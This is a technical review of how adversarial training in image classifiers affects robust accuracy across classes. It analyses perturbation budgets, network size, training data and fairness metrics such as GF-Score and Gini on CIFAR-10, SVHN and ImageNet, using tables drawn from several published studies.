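Robust accuracy depends on two perturbation budgets. The training budget limits the attack that creates the training images, so changing it produces a different model with different decision boundaries. The test budget limits the attack on the finished model, and changing it makes that attack stronger or weaker without changing the model. Most of the experiments so far set both budgets to 8/255, so they can't separate the two effects.

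### A larger test budget widens the gap, then closes it

Nanda and colleagues use each image's distance from the decision boundary to plot a fixed model's robust accuracy on each class at every test budget ε. At ε = 0, the gap between two classes is their gap in clean accuracy. At a very large ε, the attack succeeds on every image, so all classes are at 0% and the gap is zero.

Suppose that the distances of a class's images from the boundary follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that images the model already misclassifies count as negative distances. The robust accuracy of the class is then

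Φ( (μ − ε) / σ )

where Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. The table shows an invented hard class with μ = 6/255 and an easy class with μ = 12/255, both with σ = 6/255.

| Test budget | Hard class | Easy class | Gap | Easy ÷ hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 97.7 | 13.6 | 1.2 |
| 4/255 | 63.1 | 90.9 | 27.8 | 1.4 |
| 8/255 | 36.9 | 74.8 | 37.8 | 2.0 |
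| 16/255 | 4.8 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 5.3 |
| 24/255 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 17 |

The gap peaks at 9/255, halfway between the two means, where the average accuracy is exactly 50%. PGD-trained CIFAR-10 models average roughly 50% at the usual 8/255, so that budget is probably close to the one at which their gap is widest. The ratio of the two accuracies, however, keeps growing with the budget. At 24/255, where the gap has almost closed, an image from the easy class is still 17 times as likely to be classified correctly under attack as one from the hard class.

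Results pieced together from two papers suggest that real models follow the same curve. Ma, Wang and Liu, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022), tested models at attack budgets of 16/255 and 20/255. The next table combines their results for a PGD-trained ResNet-18 with those of Xu and colleagues for a PreAct-ResNet18 at 0 and 8/255. Both networks were trained with a budget of 8/255, and the attack is 20-step PGD.

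| Test budget | Average accuracy | Class-wise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.8 | 85 |
| 8/255 | 44.7 | 243 |
| 16/255 | 11.2 | 50 |
| 20/255 | 5.0 | 16 |

The differences between the two networks and their training runs are hardly enough to explain a fivefold drop in variance from 8/255 to 16/255. In Ma and colleagues' paper, all 12 PGD-trained CIFAR-10 models have lower variance at 20/255 than at 16/255 under each of three attacks.

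The gap follows the same curve under standard training, but it peaks and closes again well below 8/255. Pethick and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 model at several budgets and found clear differences between classes, which they take as a sign that the disparity comes from the dataset and not from adversarial training.

The budget at which the gap peaks should also depend on the dataset. In the simplest models of Nanda and colleagues, for which they could calculate distances exactly, the median distance to the boundary was 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 on CIFAR-100. A single budget can therefore fall before the peak on one dataset and after it on another. To avoid choosing a budget, they compare the areas under the curves over the whole range of budgets. In the two-class illustration, the area is 46% smaller for the hard class than for the easy class.

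### Training with larger budgets

Ma and colleagues were interested in the other budget. They trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-32-10 with training budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16/255, using both PGD training and TRADES, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then attacked every model with FGSM, 20-step PGD and C&W. The table gives average robust accuracy and class-wise variance for PGD training on CIFAR-10, at a test budget of 16/255. (A variance of 0.01 in the paper equals 100 squared points here.)

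| Network | Training budget | FGSM, average | FGSM, variance | PGD, average | PGD, variance | C&W, average | C&W, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 29.0 | 190 | 3.5 | 10 | 3.6 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 39.0 | 234 | 11.2 | 50 | 12.1 | 61 |
| ResNet-18 | 12/255 | 42.0 | 312 | 19.4 | 98 | 19.4 | 109 |
| ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 42.9 | 352 | 22.5 | 128 | 22.0 | 138 |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 28.9 | 124 | 3.3 | 7 | 3.5 | 7 |
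| ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 37.7 | 236 | 13.1 | 56 | 14.1 | 68 |
| ResNet-50 | 12/255 | 39.3 | 315 | 20.9 | 107 | 20.2 | 116 |
| ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 41.3 | 389 | 23.9 | 154 | 22.6 | 161 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | 4/255 | 39.2 | 230 | 5.2 | 16 | 4.0 | 9 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | 8/255 | 40.7 | 246 | 13.6 | 93 | 12.8 | 74 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | 12/255 | 41.5 | 258 | 15.6 | 96 | 15.7 | 96 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | 16/255 | 43.4 | 273 | 17.1 | 104 | 17.1 | 100 |

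Average robustness and the variance between classes both rise with every increase in the training budget, and Ma and colleagues conclude that average robustness conflicts with fairness between classes. The pattern holds in nearly all their other results. Their tests on two datasets, with two training methods, three networks, three attacks and two test budgets, give 72 sequences of four training budgets, or 216 steps from one budget to the next. The average rises in all 216 steps. The variance rises in 215 and stays the same in one, for a WideResNet trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10.

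The 72 sequences come from only 48 trained models, so they aren't independent confirmations, and the paper gives no error bars. Some of the published numbers also look like copying errors. For the PGD-trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10, the FGSM results at 20/255 are nearly identical to the PGD results at 16/255. For the WideResNets trained with TRADES, average accuracy under PGD is the same at both test budgets. Neither problem affects the FGSM results in the table, and the rise still appears when only the two smaller networks are counted.

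CIFAR-100 shows the same trend at lower accuracies. For a ResNet-18 trained with PGD and attacked with PGD at 16/255, average robust accuracy rises from 1.8% at the smallest training budget to 9.0% at the largest, and the variance across classes rises from 19 to 112 squared percentage points. Chance adds only about 8 squared percentage points at 9% accuracy, so it does not explain the increase in variance.

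### Does a rising variance mean that weak classes lose?

All of these tests use a budget one to five times the training budget. A model trained at 4/255 has an average accuracy of about 3.5% under PGD at 16/255, so its class accuracies can differ very little. Any training that raises the average from near zero allows them to differ more.

In the two-class illustration, the hard class has a robust accuracy of 4.8% and the easy class 25.2% at a test budget of 16/255. If training with a larger budget moves the images of both classes 4/255 farther from the boundary, the accuracies rise to 15.9% and 50%. The gap grows from 20.5 to 34.1 points, even though both classes move the same distance and the hard class's accuracy more than triples. The ratio of the easy class's accuracy to the hard class's falls from 5.3 to 3.1.

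The PGD results of Ma and colleagues show the same combination. For the ResNet-18, the ratio of the standard deviation of the class accuracies to their average falls from 0.89 at the smallest training budget to 0.50 at the largest. Class accuracies in the other two networks also become more equal by this measure. Under FGSM, where the averages are far from zero, the ratio rises for the ResNet-50 (from 0.39 to 0.48), falls slightly for the ResNet-18 and hardly changes for the WideResNet. The variance can therefore grow even when every class benefits, so the accuracies of individual classes are needed to tell whether the weak ones are worse off.

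Ma and colleagues report four classes for one set of models, the PGD-trained ResNet-50s under FGSM at 16/255:

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 |

The weak classes do lose accuracy here, which Ma and colleagues interpret as adversarial training sacrificing vulnerable classes to improve the average. But the losses are small compared with the gains. The gap between ships and cats grows by 32.4 points, of which 28.2 come from the improvement on ships and 4.2 from the decline on cats. The decline on cats is about three standard errors and the decline on deer is a little over two, not counting variation between training runs. The declines are steady across four models, which is stronger evidence that they are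 real than a comparison of any two models would be.

A bigger doubt is that FGSM, which takes a single step, is poor at finding perturbations at a budget as large as 16/255. The ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 4/255 scores 28.9% under FGSM but 3.3% under PGD, a stronger attack. With a training budget of 16/255, the score drops less, from 41.3% to 23.9%, so FGSM overstates the first model's robustness more.

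In the first model, a class that is weaker than average can have at most 3.3% robust accuracy under PGD, so a larger training budget can lower that accuracy by at most 3.3 points. The 4.2-point decline on cats may reflect weaker resistance to FGSM only. The published figures don't include PGD accuracy on cats, which could be slightly lower or even higher after training with the larger budget.

### The theoretical argument

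Ma and colleagues also analyse a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes, much like the model of Xu and colleagues. In both models, adversarial training shifts the best boundary towards the class with the larger spread. A larger training budget shifts it farther, which lowers accuracy on the spread-out class and raises it on the compact class. Average robust accuracy improves as the training budget grows, as long as it stays below the test budget.

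The numbers below come from a new calculation that uses the settings from Xu and colleagues' illustration (centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), variances of 2 and 1). The test budget is 1 throughout.

| Training budget | Spread-out class | Compact class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 84.5 | 87.3 |
| 0.5 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| 1 | 85.4 | 91.0 | 88.2 |

The spread-out class loses 4.6 points and the compact class gains 6.5. Ma and colleagues describe this kind of sacrifice, and it happens here even though the attack is not weak.

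The example also contradicts their theorem that the class-wise variance always increases with the training budget in this setting, since the gap shrinks from 5.5 points to 0.2 before growing to 5.7 in the other direction. They prove that one class loses accuracy while the other gains, and infer that the gap widens, but this follows only if the class that loses accuracy is already the weaker one. With standard training and a large test budget, the compact class can be weaker, because an attack of fixed size covers more of its standard deviations.

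On CIFAR-10, cats and deer are already weak classes at the smallest training budget, so the missing condition is probably met there. If so, the theory gives a reason to expect weak classes to lose accuracy, but it doesn't estimate how much they lose in a deep network. It also assumes the same training budget for all classes. According to the analysis in *DAFA*, if the budgets differ, the class with the larger budget has the lower clean error.

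### Training beyond the test budget

In the CIFAR-100 study, Ahn varied the training budget of PGD training and TRADES from 1/255 to 16/255 and tested every model with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The largest training budget was therefore twice the test budget.

Average robust accuracy improved as the training budget increased to 8/255. At larger budgets, it barely changed with PGD training and fell with TRADES. Clean accuracy declined over the whole range, and the standard deviation of the class accuracies tended to increase. With PGD training at 8/255, robust accuracy averaged 22.3% with a standard deviation of 17.5 points, and it ranged from 0% for the worst class to 65% for the best.

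Both studies find that robust accuracy varies more across classes as the training budget grows. They seem to disagree about whether larger training budgets make models more robust, since average robust accuracy in Ma and colleagues' tests keeps rising up to 16/255, including on CIFAR-100. The test budgets can explain this, because Ma and colleagues never train with a larger budget than they test with, and the average in Ahn's tests stops improving once the training budget reaches the test budget. The results suggest that raising the training budget up to the test budget improves average robustness but widens the spread between classes. Beyond that point, the spread still tends to widen, with little or no gain in average robustness.

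The flat part of Ahn's curve is also harder to explain by accuracies being too close to zero to fall much further. If the average stays the same while the classes' robust accuracies spread out, some classes must be losing accuracy. Ahn shows results for the full range of budgets only in charts, so the size of these losses is uncertain.

Chairs and foxes illustrate the extremes. At a training budget of 16/255, clean accuracy on chairs was still close to the standard model's, and robust accuracy was less than 15 points lower. The PGD-trained model's clean accuracy on foxes fell below 20% as the training budget grew, while its robust accuracy stayed below 5% at every budget.

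Ahn attributes part of the problem to robust overfitting. The model trained at 1/255 reached more than 80% robust accuracy on its training images of foxes and 0% on the test images. If the training figure comes from attacks at 1/255, as is usual, the two accuracies were also measured at different budgets. A model trained only on changes of 1/255 would probably fail at 8/255 even on its training images. Attacking the training and test images with the same budget would show how much of the difference is due to overfitting.

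### Raising both budgets together

Someone who expects stronger attacks would normally train against them too. Pethick and colleagues used PGD training on CIFAR-10 with the same budget for training and testing, either 8/255 or 12/255. They report robust accuracy averaged over all classes, averaged over the two weakest classes, and for the worst class alone. The row for the other eight classes is calculated from the first two averages.

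| Classes | Clean, 8/255 | Clean, 12/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.4 | 75.1 | 51.4 | 40.5 |
| Other eight | 86.6 | 82.4 | 58.2 | 47.7 |
| Two weakest | 65.9 | 45.7 | 24.0 | 11.8 |
| Worst | 63.3 | 38.5 | 23.5 | 9.3 |

As the perturbation budget increases, the two weakest classes lose 12.2 points of robust accuracy and the other eight lose 10.5, so the gap between the groups widens only from 34.2 to 35.9 points. But because the weakest two start much lower, they lose half of their robust accuracy, while the others lose less than a fifth. In log-odds, the weakest two fall about twice as far as the other eight.

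Clean accuracy falls much less evenly, by 20 points for the two weakest classes and 4 for the rest, which widens the gap between them from 20.7 to 36.8 points. If the same two classes are weakest on both measures, their boundary error shrinks from 41.9% to 33.9%. Their robust accuracy falls because the model trained with the larger budget misclassifies many of their images even without an attack, as with Ahn's foxes.

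This compares two models, each trained once, and results for the weakest classes vary between training runs. Over three runs at 8/255, the two weakest classes averaged 64.7% clean accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The result at 12/255 is 19 points, or seven standard deviations, below that average.

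## How the gap changes with model size, architecture and training data

Xu and colleagues trained two networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with PGD training and published results for all ten classes. The table shows the robust accuracies under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Class | PreAct-ResNet18 | WideResNet-28 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 65.7 | 70.7 | +5.0 |
| Ship | 59.2 | 59.2 | 0.0 |
| Truck | 57.7 | 60.6 | +2.9 |
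| Airplane | 55.1 | 58.6 | +3.5 |
| Horse | 53.0 | 59.3 | +6.3 |
| Frog | 48.5 | 39.1 | −9.4 |
| Dog | 33.6 | 38.4 | +4.8 |
| Bird | 31.6 | 34.2 | +2.6 |
| Deer | 25.3 | 24.5 | −0.8 |
| Cat | 17.3 | 22.8 | +5.5 |
| Average | 44.7 | 46.7 | +2.0 |
| Gap | 48.4 | 47.9 | −0.5 |
| Variance | 243 | 257 | +14 |

The larger network is about 5 points more robust on both cats and cars, so the gap between them hardly changes. Deer gain nothing.

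Frogs lose 9.4 points of robust accuracy, more than four standard errors, although their clean accuracy is nearly the same in both networks (87.4% and 87.6%). Model size is probably not the cause, because frogs had a robust accuracy of 57.4% in the WideResNet-32-10 of Tian and colleagues, close behind horses. An unlucky training run or a misprint could explain the drop. If the published error rate of 60.9% should be 50.9%, frogs would be at 49.1% and the average would be 47.7%, close to the 47.8% that the paper gives elsewhere for this network. But the paper's two averages for the smaller network also differ by a point, so the match is only weak evidence of a misprint.

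### Does a larger network help the worst class?

Three groups have published average and worst-class results for an 18-layer network and a WideResNet under the same training method. Each table cell lists the smaller network's result first.

| Training | Source | Attack | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Xu and colleagues | PGD | 43.6 → 47.8 | 17.3 → 21.2 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | Xu and colleagues | PGD | 42.3 → 47.2 | 15.3 → 23.3 |
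| TRADES, β = 6 | Xu and colleagues | PGD | 50.7 → 52.7 | 22.4 → 28.2 |
| PGD training | Zhi and colleagues | AutoAttack | 47.0 → 47.5 | 18.8 → 22.3 |
| TRADES | Zhi and colleagues | AutoAttack | 49.5 → 52.2 | 24.5 → 27.7 |
| TRADES | Jin and colleagues | AutoAttack | 49.1 → 52.5 | 20.7 → 23.2 |

Worst-class accuracy rises in all six pairs, by 4.5 points on average. In a seventh pair, the TRADES models of Li and Liu, it falls from 21.7% to 20.9%, which brings the mean gain over all seven to 3.7 points. Pethick and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.5 points in worst-class accuracy between training runs. If these models vary as much, the mean gain has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the improvement is probably real.

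It is less clear that larger networks treat classes more equally. Across the six pairs in the table, average accuracy rises by 3.0 points, while the gap between the average and the worst class narrows by only 1.5 points, about one standard error. Only the first pair from Xu and colleagues includes the best class, and in that pair the gap between the best and worst classes stayed the same.

Ma and colleagues trained three networks with PGD at 8/255 and attacked them at 16/255. Under the PGD attack, the relative spread of the class accuracies (the standard deviation divided by the average) is 0.63 for the ResNet-18, 0.57 for the ResNet-50 and 0.71 for the WideResNet-32-10. The C&W attack puts the networks in the same order. The spread does not rise or fall steadily with size across these networks, since the ResNet-50 is the middle one in size but has the lowest spread. Each network was trained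 only once, so the differences may be noise.

### Different architectures, the same weak classes

Benz and colleagues asked whether a class that is weak in one architecture is also weak in another. They subtracted each network's average accuracy from its class accuracies, which leaves a profile of deviations, and compared networks by cosine similarity. For two profiles d and e, this is

cos(d, e) = Σᵢ dᵢeᵢ / √( Σᵢ dᵢ² · Σᵢ eᵢ² )

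The value is 1 if the profiles are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. (Benz and colleagues appear to have applied the formula to the deviations. Raw accuracies on an easy dataset such as MNIST are all close to 100%, which would put the similarity near 1, but they report 0.64.)

| Dataset | Training | Similarity between networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 0.64 |
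| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | Standard | about 0.84 on average |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | above 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | above 0.83 |
| ImageNet | Standard | above 0.88 |
| ImageNet | PGD training, ℓ2 limit of 3.0 | above 0.92 |

The last row covers five networks. Changing the optimiser, weight decay or learning-rate schedule of a CIFAR-10 network had even less effect, with similarities above 0.97. Benz and colleagues conclude that the differences between classes come from the dataset, not the architecture or optimiser.

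These profiles, including those of the adversarially trained networks, appear to describe clean accuracy. The published CIFAR-10 tables allow the same similarity calculation for robust accuracy. The two networks of Xu and colleagues have a similarity of 0.96. Their smaller network and the WideResNet-32-10 of Tian and colleagues have a similarity of 0.99, although they differ in size, code and research group. The two large networks have the lowest similarity, 0.94, largely because of the frog class.

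All of these values are probably a little too high because researchers test the networks on the same images, so a class that happens to have difficult test images looks weak in every network. Benz and colleagues point out that robust ImageNet networks resemble one another more than standard ones do, and suggest that robust networks learn similar features. A simpler possibility is that adversarial training widens the real differences between classes, so random error makes up a smaller part of each profile and the correlation rises.

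Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the deviations. If every deviation in one profile were twice the matching deviation in another, the gap would be twice as large, but the similarity between the two profiles would still be 1. The results therefore suggest that the data determines which classes are weak, but an architecture could still make the gap larger or smaller. All of the results come from convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, might have different weak classes.

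### Are more robust models more equal?

*RobustBench* (2020) describes a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and analyzes class-wise robust accuracy for models from the leaderboard's collection. At the time, the collection held 39 CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and 17 trained against ℓ2. For both types, the relative spread of class-wise robust accuracies falls as average robust accuracy rises, with a strong linear trend for ℓ∞. The paper concludes that making models more robust reduces the disparity between classes.

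The attack in this analysis is reliable. It covers the whole test set, targets three wrong classes in turn, and uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. On average, its results are within half a point of those of the full AutoAttack evaluation.

The relative spread can fall without the gap in percentage points getting smaller. The table starts from the PreAct-ResNet18 of Xu and colleagues and adds two calculated, not measured, results, which assume that an improvement multiplies every class's odds of surviving an attack by the same number. A factor of 2.7 gives about the average robust accuracy of the best ℓ∞ model in the *RobustBench* paper (66.6%), and a factor of 4.1 gives the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024.

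| Odds multiplied by | Average | Cat | Car | Gap | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (measured) | 44.7 | 17.3 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 0.35 |
| 2.7 | 66.4 | 36.3 | 83.9 | 47.6 | 0.23 |
| 4.1 | 74.0 | 45.9 | 88.6 | 42.7 | 0.18 |

In the second row, the relative spread is a third lower but the gap has barely changed. So the trend in *RobustBench* could arise without any special benefit to the weak classes. They would still improve, since robust accuracy on cats doubles. The gap starts to shrink only when the strong classes have little room left to improve. Checking whether the most robust models follow this curve would require class-wise AutoAttack results, and the paper shows its own only in charts.

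### GF-Score and the opposite conclusion

Shah and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They applied GF-Score to 17 CIFAR-10 models and 5 ImageNet models from RobustBench, and report that more robust models tend to have larger differences between classes.

GF-Score does not measure accuracy under attack. For an image x of class y, it computes

g(x) = √(π/2) · max( p_y − max over j ≠ y of pⱼ, 0 )

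where p_y is the model's confidence in the correct class and pⱼ its confidence in class j. The result is a lower bound on the image's ℓ2 distance from the decision boundary, and the score of a class is the average over its images. The gap here is between class scores instead of accuracies.

Shah and colleagues describe the correlation between average score and gap as clearly positive but give no coefficient. The correlation calculated from their table of 17 CIFAR-10 models is 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.95. That interval assumes the models are independent, but several share developers and training methods, so the real uncertainty is larger.

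The choice of measure changes the answer, even within their table:

| Measure of robustness | Measure of inequality | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average GF-Score | Gap | 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.95 |
| AutoAttack accuracy | Gap | 0.55 | 0.09 to 0.81 |
| AutoAttack accuracy | Gini coefficient | −0.64 | −0.86 to −0.23 |

The correlation with the gap is much weaker when AutoAttack accuracy is the measure of robustness. When the Gini coefficient, a relative measure, is used for inequality, more robust models are more equal across classes, which agrees with the trend in *RobustBench*. Most of the disagreement between the two papers therefore arises because one measures inequality in absolute terms and the other in relative terms.

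The five ImageNet models show the same pattern, with the gap growing from 1.13 to 1.23 and the Gini coefficient falling from 0.45 to 0.30 as the average score rises. But the worst of the thousand classes scores between 0.000 and 0.009 in every model, so the gap is practically the best class's score and mainly reflects how confident the model is on that class.

### What confidence does to the score

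Part of the correlation between average score and gap arises because the score depends on the model's confidence. If two models differ only in confidence, the more confident one has higher scores for every class, and so a higher average and a larger gap. This would produce a positive correlation even among models that an attacker could fool equally often.

Suppose a model with flat confidence gives an image a raw score of 0.6 for the correct class and 0.3 for the runner-up. For CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues convert each raw score into a confidence with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives confidences of 0.65 and 0.57 and a bound of 0.09. Multiplying all the model's raw scores by 10 would change the bound but not the model's predictions on clean or attacked images, so its robust accuracy would stay the same.

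It would not necessarily rise. With raw scores of 6 and 3, the confidences are 0.998 and 0.953, and the bound is only 0.06, because the sigmoid pushes both values close to 1. A low score can come from a flat model or from one whose raw scores are all high. It doesn't prove that the model is easy to attack, since it is only a lower bound.

Adjusting the temperature, a constant that rescales the raw scores, helps tell the two cases apart. If the temperature divides the scores, as is usual, a temperature of 2.7 lowers the first bound from 0.09 to 0.03 and raises the second from 0.06 to 0.19. Shah and colleagues chose 2.7 because it makes the models' average scores agree best with the ranking by clean accuracy, so the adjustment doesn't require attacking the models. The adjustment improves the rank correlation with RobustBench's robust accuracies from 0.66 to 0.87.

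The models Wu2020 and Augustin2020 have nearly equal AutoAttack accuracy (73.7% and 72.9%), but their average scores are 0.105 and 0.488. The temperature adjustment narrows this difference, changing the scores to 0.173 and 0.304. The rise for Wu2020 suggests that its low score came from high raw scores, not flat confidence.

The adjustment also affects the comparison between classes, but the published class scores and gaps are unadjusted. Shah and colleagues call Wu2020 the fairest of the 17 models because it has the smallest gap, 0.11. Its highest class score is only 0.158, so the gap could hardly be large. Wu2020 ranks eleventh by the Gini coefficient. Augustin2020 has the largest gap, 0.43, but the fifth-lowest Gini coefficient.

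The same problem may affect many other models. *RobustBench* finds that most adversarially trained models are underconfident, meaning their confidence is lower than their accuracy. The difference averages 21 percentage points for its ℓ∞ models, compared with 4 for a standard model, and reaches 70 in one case. Comparing GF-Score gaps between models is therefore much riskier than using the score to rank the classes of one model.

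### Separating size from training data

Leaderboard models often differ in both size and training data, so a large model's strong result may have little to do with its size. A leaderboard snapshot in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) includes three models from one research group that show the two effects separately. Without extra data, going from a WideResNet-34-20 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised average robust accuracy from 56.8% to 57.1%. Adding extra training images to the larger network raised it to 65.9%.

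Adding generated images to the training set also helps. These come from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into new images. On the *RobustBench* leaderboard, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with such images has a robust accuracy of 64.2%, and a deeper WideResNet-106-16 has 64.6%. The same developers reached 66.6% with a WideResNet-70-16 and extra real images. For networks of this size, the choice of data affects average robust accuracy far more than extra layers do.

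These figures don't show which classes benefit. Shah and colleagues give class scores for two groups of ℓ2 models that differ in size or training data. The same developers built all the models in the first group. The model trained on extra real images appears to have the same network architecture as the largest model trained on generated images.

| Model | AutoAttack accuracy | Cat score | Automobile score | Gap | Gini |
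|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi, ResNet-18, generated images | 75.9 | 0.121 | 0.447 | 0.326 | 0.193 |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-28, generated images | 78.8 | 0.144 | 0.502 | 0.359 | 0.191 |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70, generated images | 80.4 | 0.166 | 0.527 | 0.360 | 0.178 |
| Rebuffi, extra real images | 82.3 | 0.283 | 0.616 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| Augustin, WideResNet | 76.3 | 0.242 | 0.628 | 0.385 | 0.135 |
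| Augustin, WideResNet, extra images | 78.8 | 0.335 | 0.654 | 0.319 | 0.105 |

With generated images, every class score rises with each increase in network size. From the smallest network to the largest, automobiles gain 0.080 and cats gain 0.045, so the gap widens slightly, though the Gini coefficient falls a little. Similarly, in the attack results, a larger network helps the worst class but does little to narrow the gap.

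Extra real images change the profile more. In both comparisons, the cat score rises more than the automobile score, and both measures of inequality fall. The gains are also similar in the two groups, where dogs, cats and airplanes improve most and frogs improve least or get worse. If both groups used the same extra images, the pattern may reflect what those images contain, such as many varied pictures of cats and dogs, and another collection might help other classes.

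One weakness of this evidence is that training on more data may also make a model more confident, which alone could raise the scores. Higher confidence would be less likely to raise them most for dogs, cats and airplanes in both groups, so the direction of the effect is plausible, but its size in robust accuracy is unknown. Running AutoAttack on the same six models and reporting the results by class would measure the effect directly.

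On ImageNet, three networks of increasing size from one group, a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a wide ResNet-50, have robust accuracies of 25.3%, 35.0% and 38.1%. Their Gini coefficients fall from 0.45 to 0.35 to 0.30, but the worst class scores at or near zero in all three.

### Training method and type of perturbation

The training method can also change the gap when average robustness stays the same. *RobustBench* identifies MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images, as an exception to its overall trend. At an average robust accuracy of around 57%, the MART model has a noticeably larger relative spread than other models.

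Among the four models Tian and colleagues tested, MART had the smallest gap under ordinary PGD but not under Temperature-PGD. The attack in *RobustBench* is unaffected by the scale of a model's scores, so its result supports the Temperature-PGD finding, which is less favourable to MART.

The type of perturbation used in training and testing affects which classes are least robust. In general, the classes with high clean accuracy in the *RobustBench* models also have high robust accuracy. Deer are the exception in the ℓ∞ models, where they lose far more accuracy under attack than their clean accuracy would suggest, but the ℓ2 models show no such drop. *RobustBench* suggests that the features that identify deer are especially sensitive to ℓ∞ perturbations, which can change every pixel slightly. The class scores of Shah and colleagues are consistent with this, since the lowest class in their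 ℓ2 models is always cat or dog rather than deer.

This limits the conclusion that the dataset determines which classes are weak. Bird, cat, deer and dog remain the weakest group across model sizes and architectures, but the large boundary error for deer in the earlier ℓ∞ results depends partly on the type of perturbation allowed. An evaluation with only ℓ2 perturbations could miss it.

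## The gap on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and other datasets

Tian and colleagues trained models on six datasets with and without adversarial examples, keeping the other settings the same within each dataset. The table compares the standard model's class-wise gap on clean images with the adversarially trained model's gap under PGD.

| Dataset | Standard training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked | Increase | Ratio |
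|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| SVHN | 5.5 | 37.1 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 4.9 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 | 14.9 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

The gap is wider in the second column for every dataset, but it grows by a factor of about five or more only on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, where a standard model makes few errors in any class. On the other three, standard training already leaves a gap of at least 30 points, so the ratio between the two gaps cannot be very large. On ImageNet it could not exceed 1.5, because no gap can be larger than 100 points.

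On MNIST, the ratio's denominator is also unreliable. If a standard model classifies 99.4% of the digits correctly, which is typical for a small network, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.7 points, most of the measured 0.98. The 6-point gap under attack is much larger than chance would produce.

The rows also differ in perturbation budget, which is 0.3 (76.5/255) on MNIST, 0.031 on SVHN, STL-10 and the two CIFAR datasets, and 0.007 (1.8/255) on ImageNet. Because the gap depends on the test budget, the table cannot be used to rank the datasets by how unequal their classes are.

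STL-10 is a rough control for whether low accuracy alone widens the gap. It shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 (monkeys replace frogs) but has only 500 labelled training images per class instead of 5,000. The standard model trained on it has a clean gap of 36.1 points, compared with 28.7 for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model of Xu and colleagues. Scarce data can therefore produce a clean gap at least as wide as the one adversarial training produces on CIFAR-10, which supports the view that falling accuracy explains much of the widening. The comparison is loose because the datasets also contain different photographs.

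### Digits in SVHN

Xu and colleagues report all ten digits of SVHN for a PreAct-ResNet18 with a budget of 8/255. Their error rates, converted to accuracies, run from the most robust digit to the least:

| Digit | Standard training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3 | 93.8 | 61.2 |
| 4 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| 0 | 96.4 | 91.2 | 52.8 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 92.1 | 51.0 |
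| 7 | 95.4 | 86.6 | 44.8 |
| 5 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 42.9 |
| 9 | 94.7 | 88.6 | 42.9 |
| 6 | 96.4 | 86.7 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 36.6 |
| 8 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 26.3 |
| Gap | 3.4 | 13.6 | 34.9 |
| Variance | 1.2 | 16.6 | 101.6 |

On SVHN, the gap and variance under attack are close to those Tian and colleagues measured with a ResNet-18 (37.1 points and 110 squared points), so the result replicates well.

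The digits 3 and 8 have the lowest accuracy in every column, as expected if adversarial training magnifies existing difficulty. The digit 6 does not fit this explanation, because the standard model recognises 6 and 0 equally well, but 6's accuracy under attack is 15 points lower than that of 0. Tian and colleagues found that attacks often make models mistake a 6 for an 8 or an 8 for a 6, which they attribute to the digits' similar shapes. Like deer on CIFAR-10, 6 on SVHN is a class whose weakness does not show in clean accuracy.

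SVHN is also unbalanced, with about three times as many training images of 1 as of 9. Frequency may contribute to the gap, since the most common digit is the most robust and 8 is among the rarest. However, 0 is about as rare as 8 but twice as robust, and 3 is the third most common digit but the second least robust.

The same paper gives average and worst-class robust accuracy for two networks:

| Training | PreAct-ResNet18, average | PreAct-ResNet18, worst | WideResNet-28, average | WideResNet-28, worst |
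|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 53.6 | 26.3 | 53.3 | 28.8 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 52.0 | 21.7 | 51.9 | 26.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 56.9 | 23.4 | 57.3 | 29.4 |

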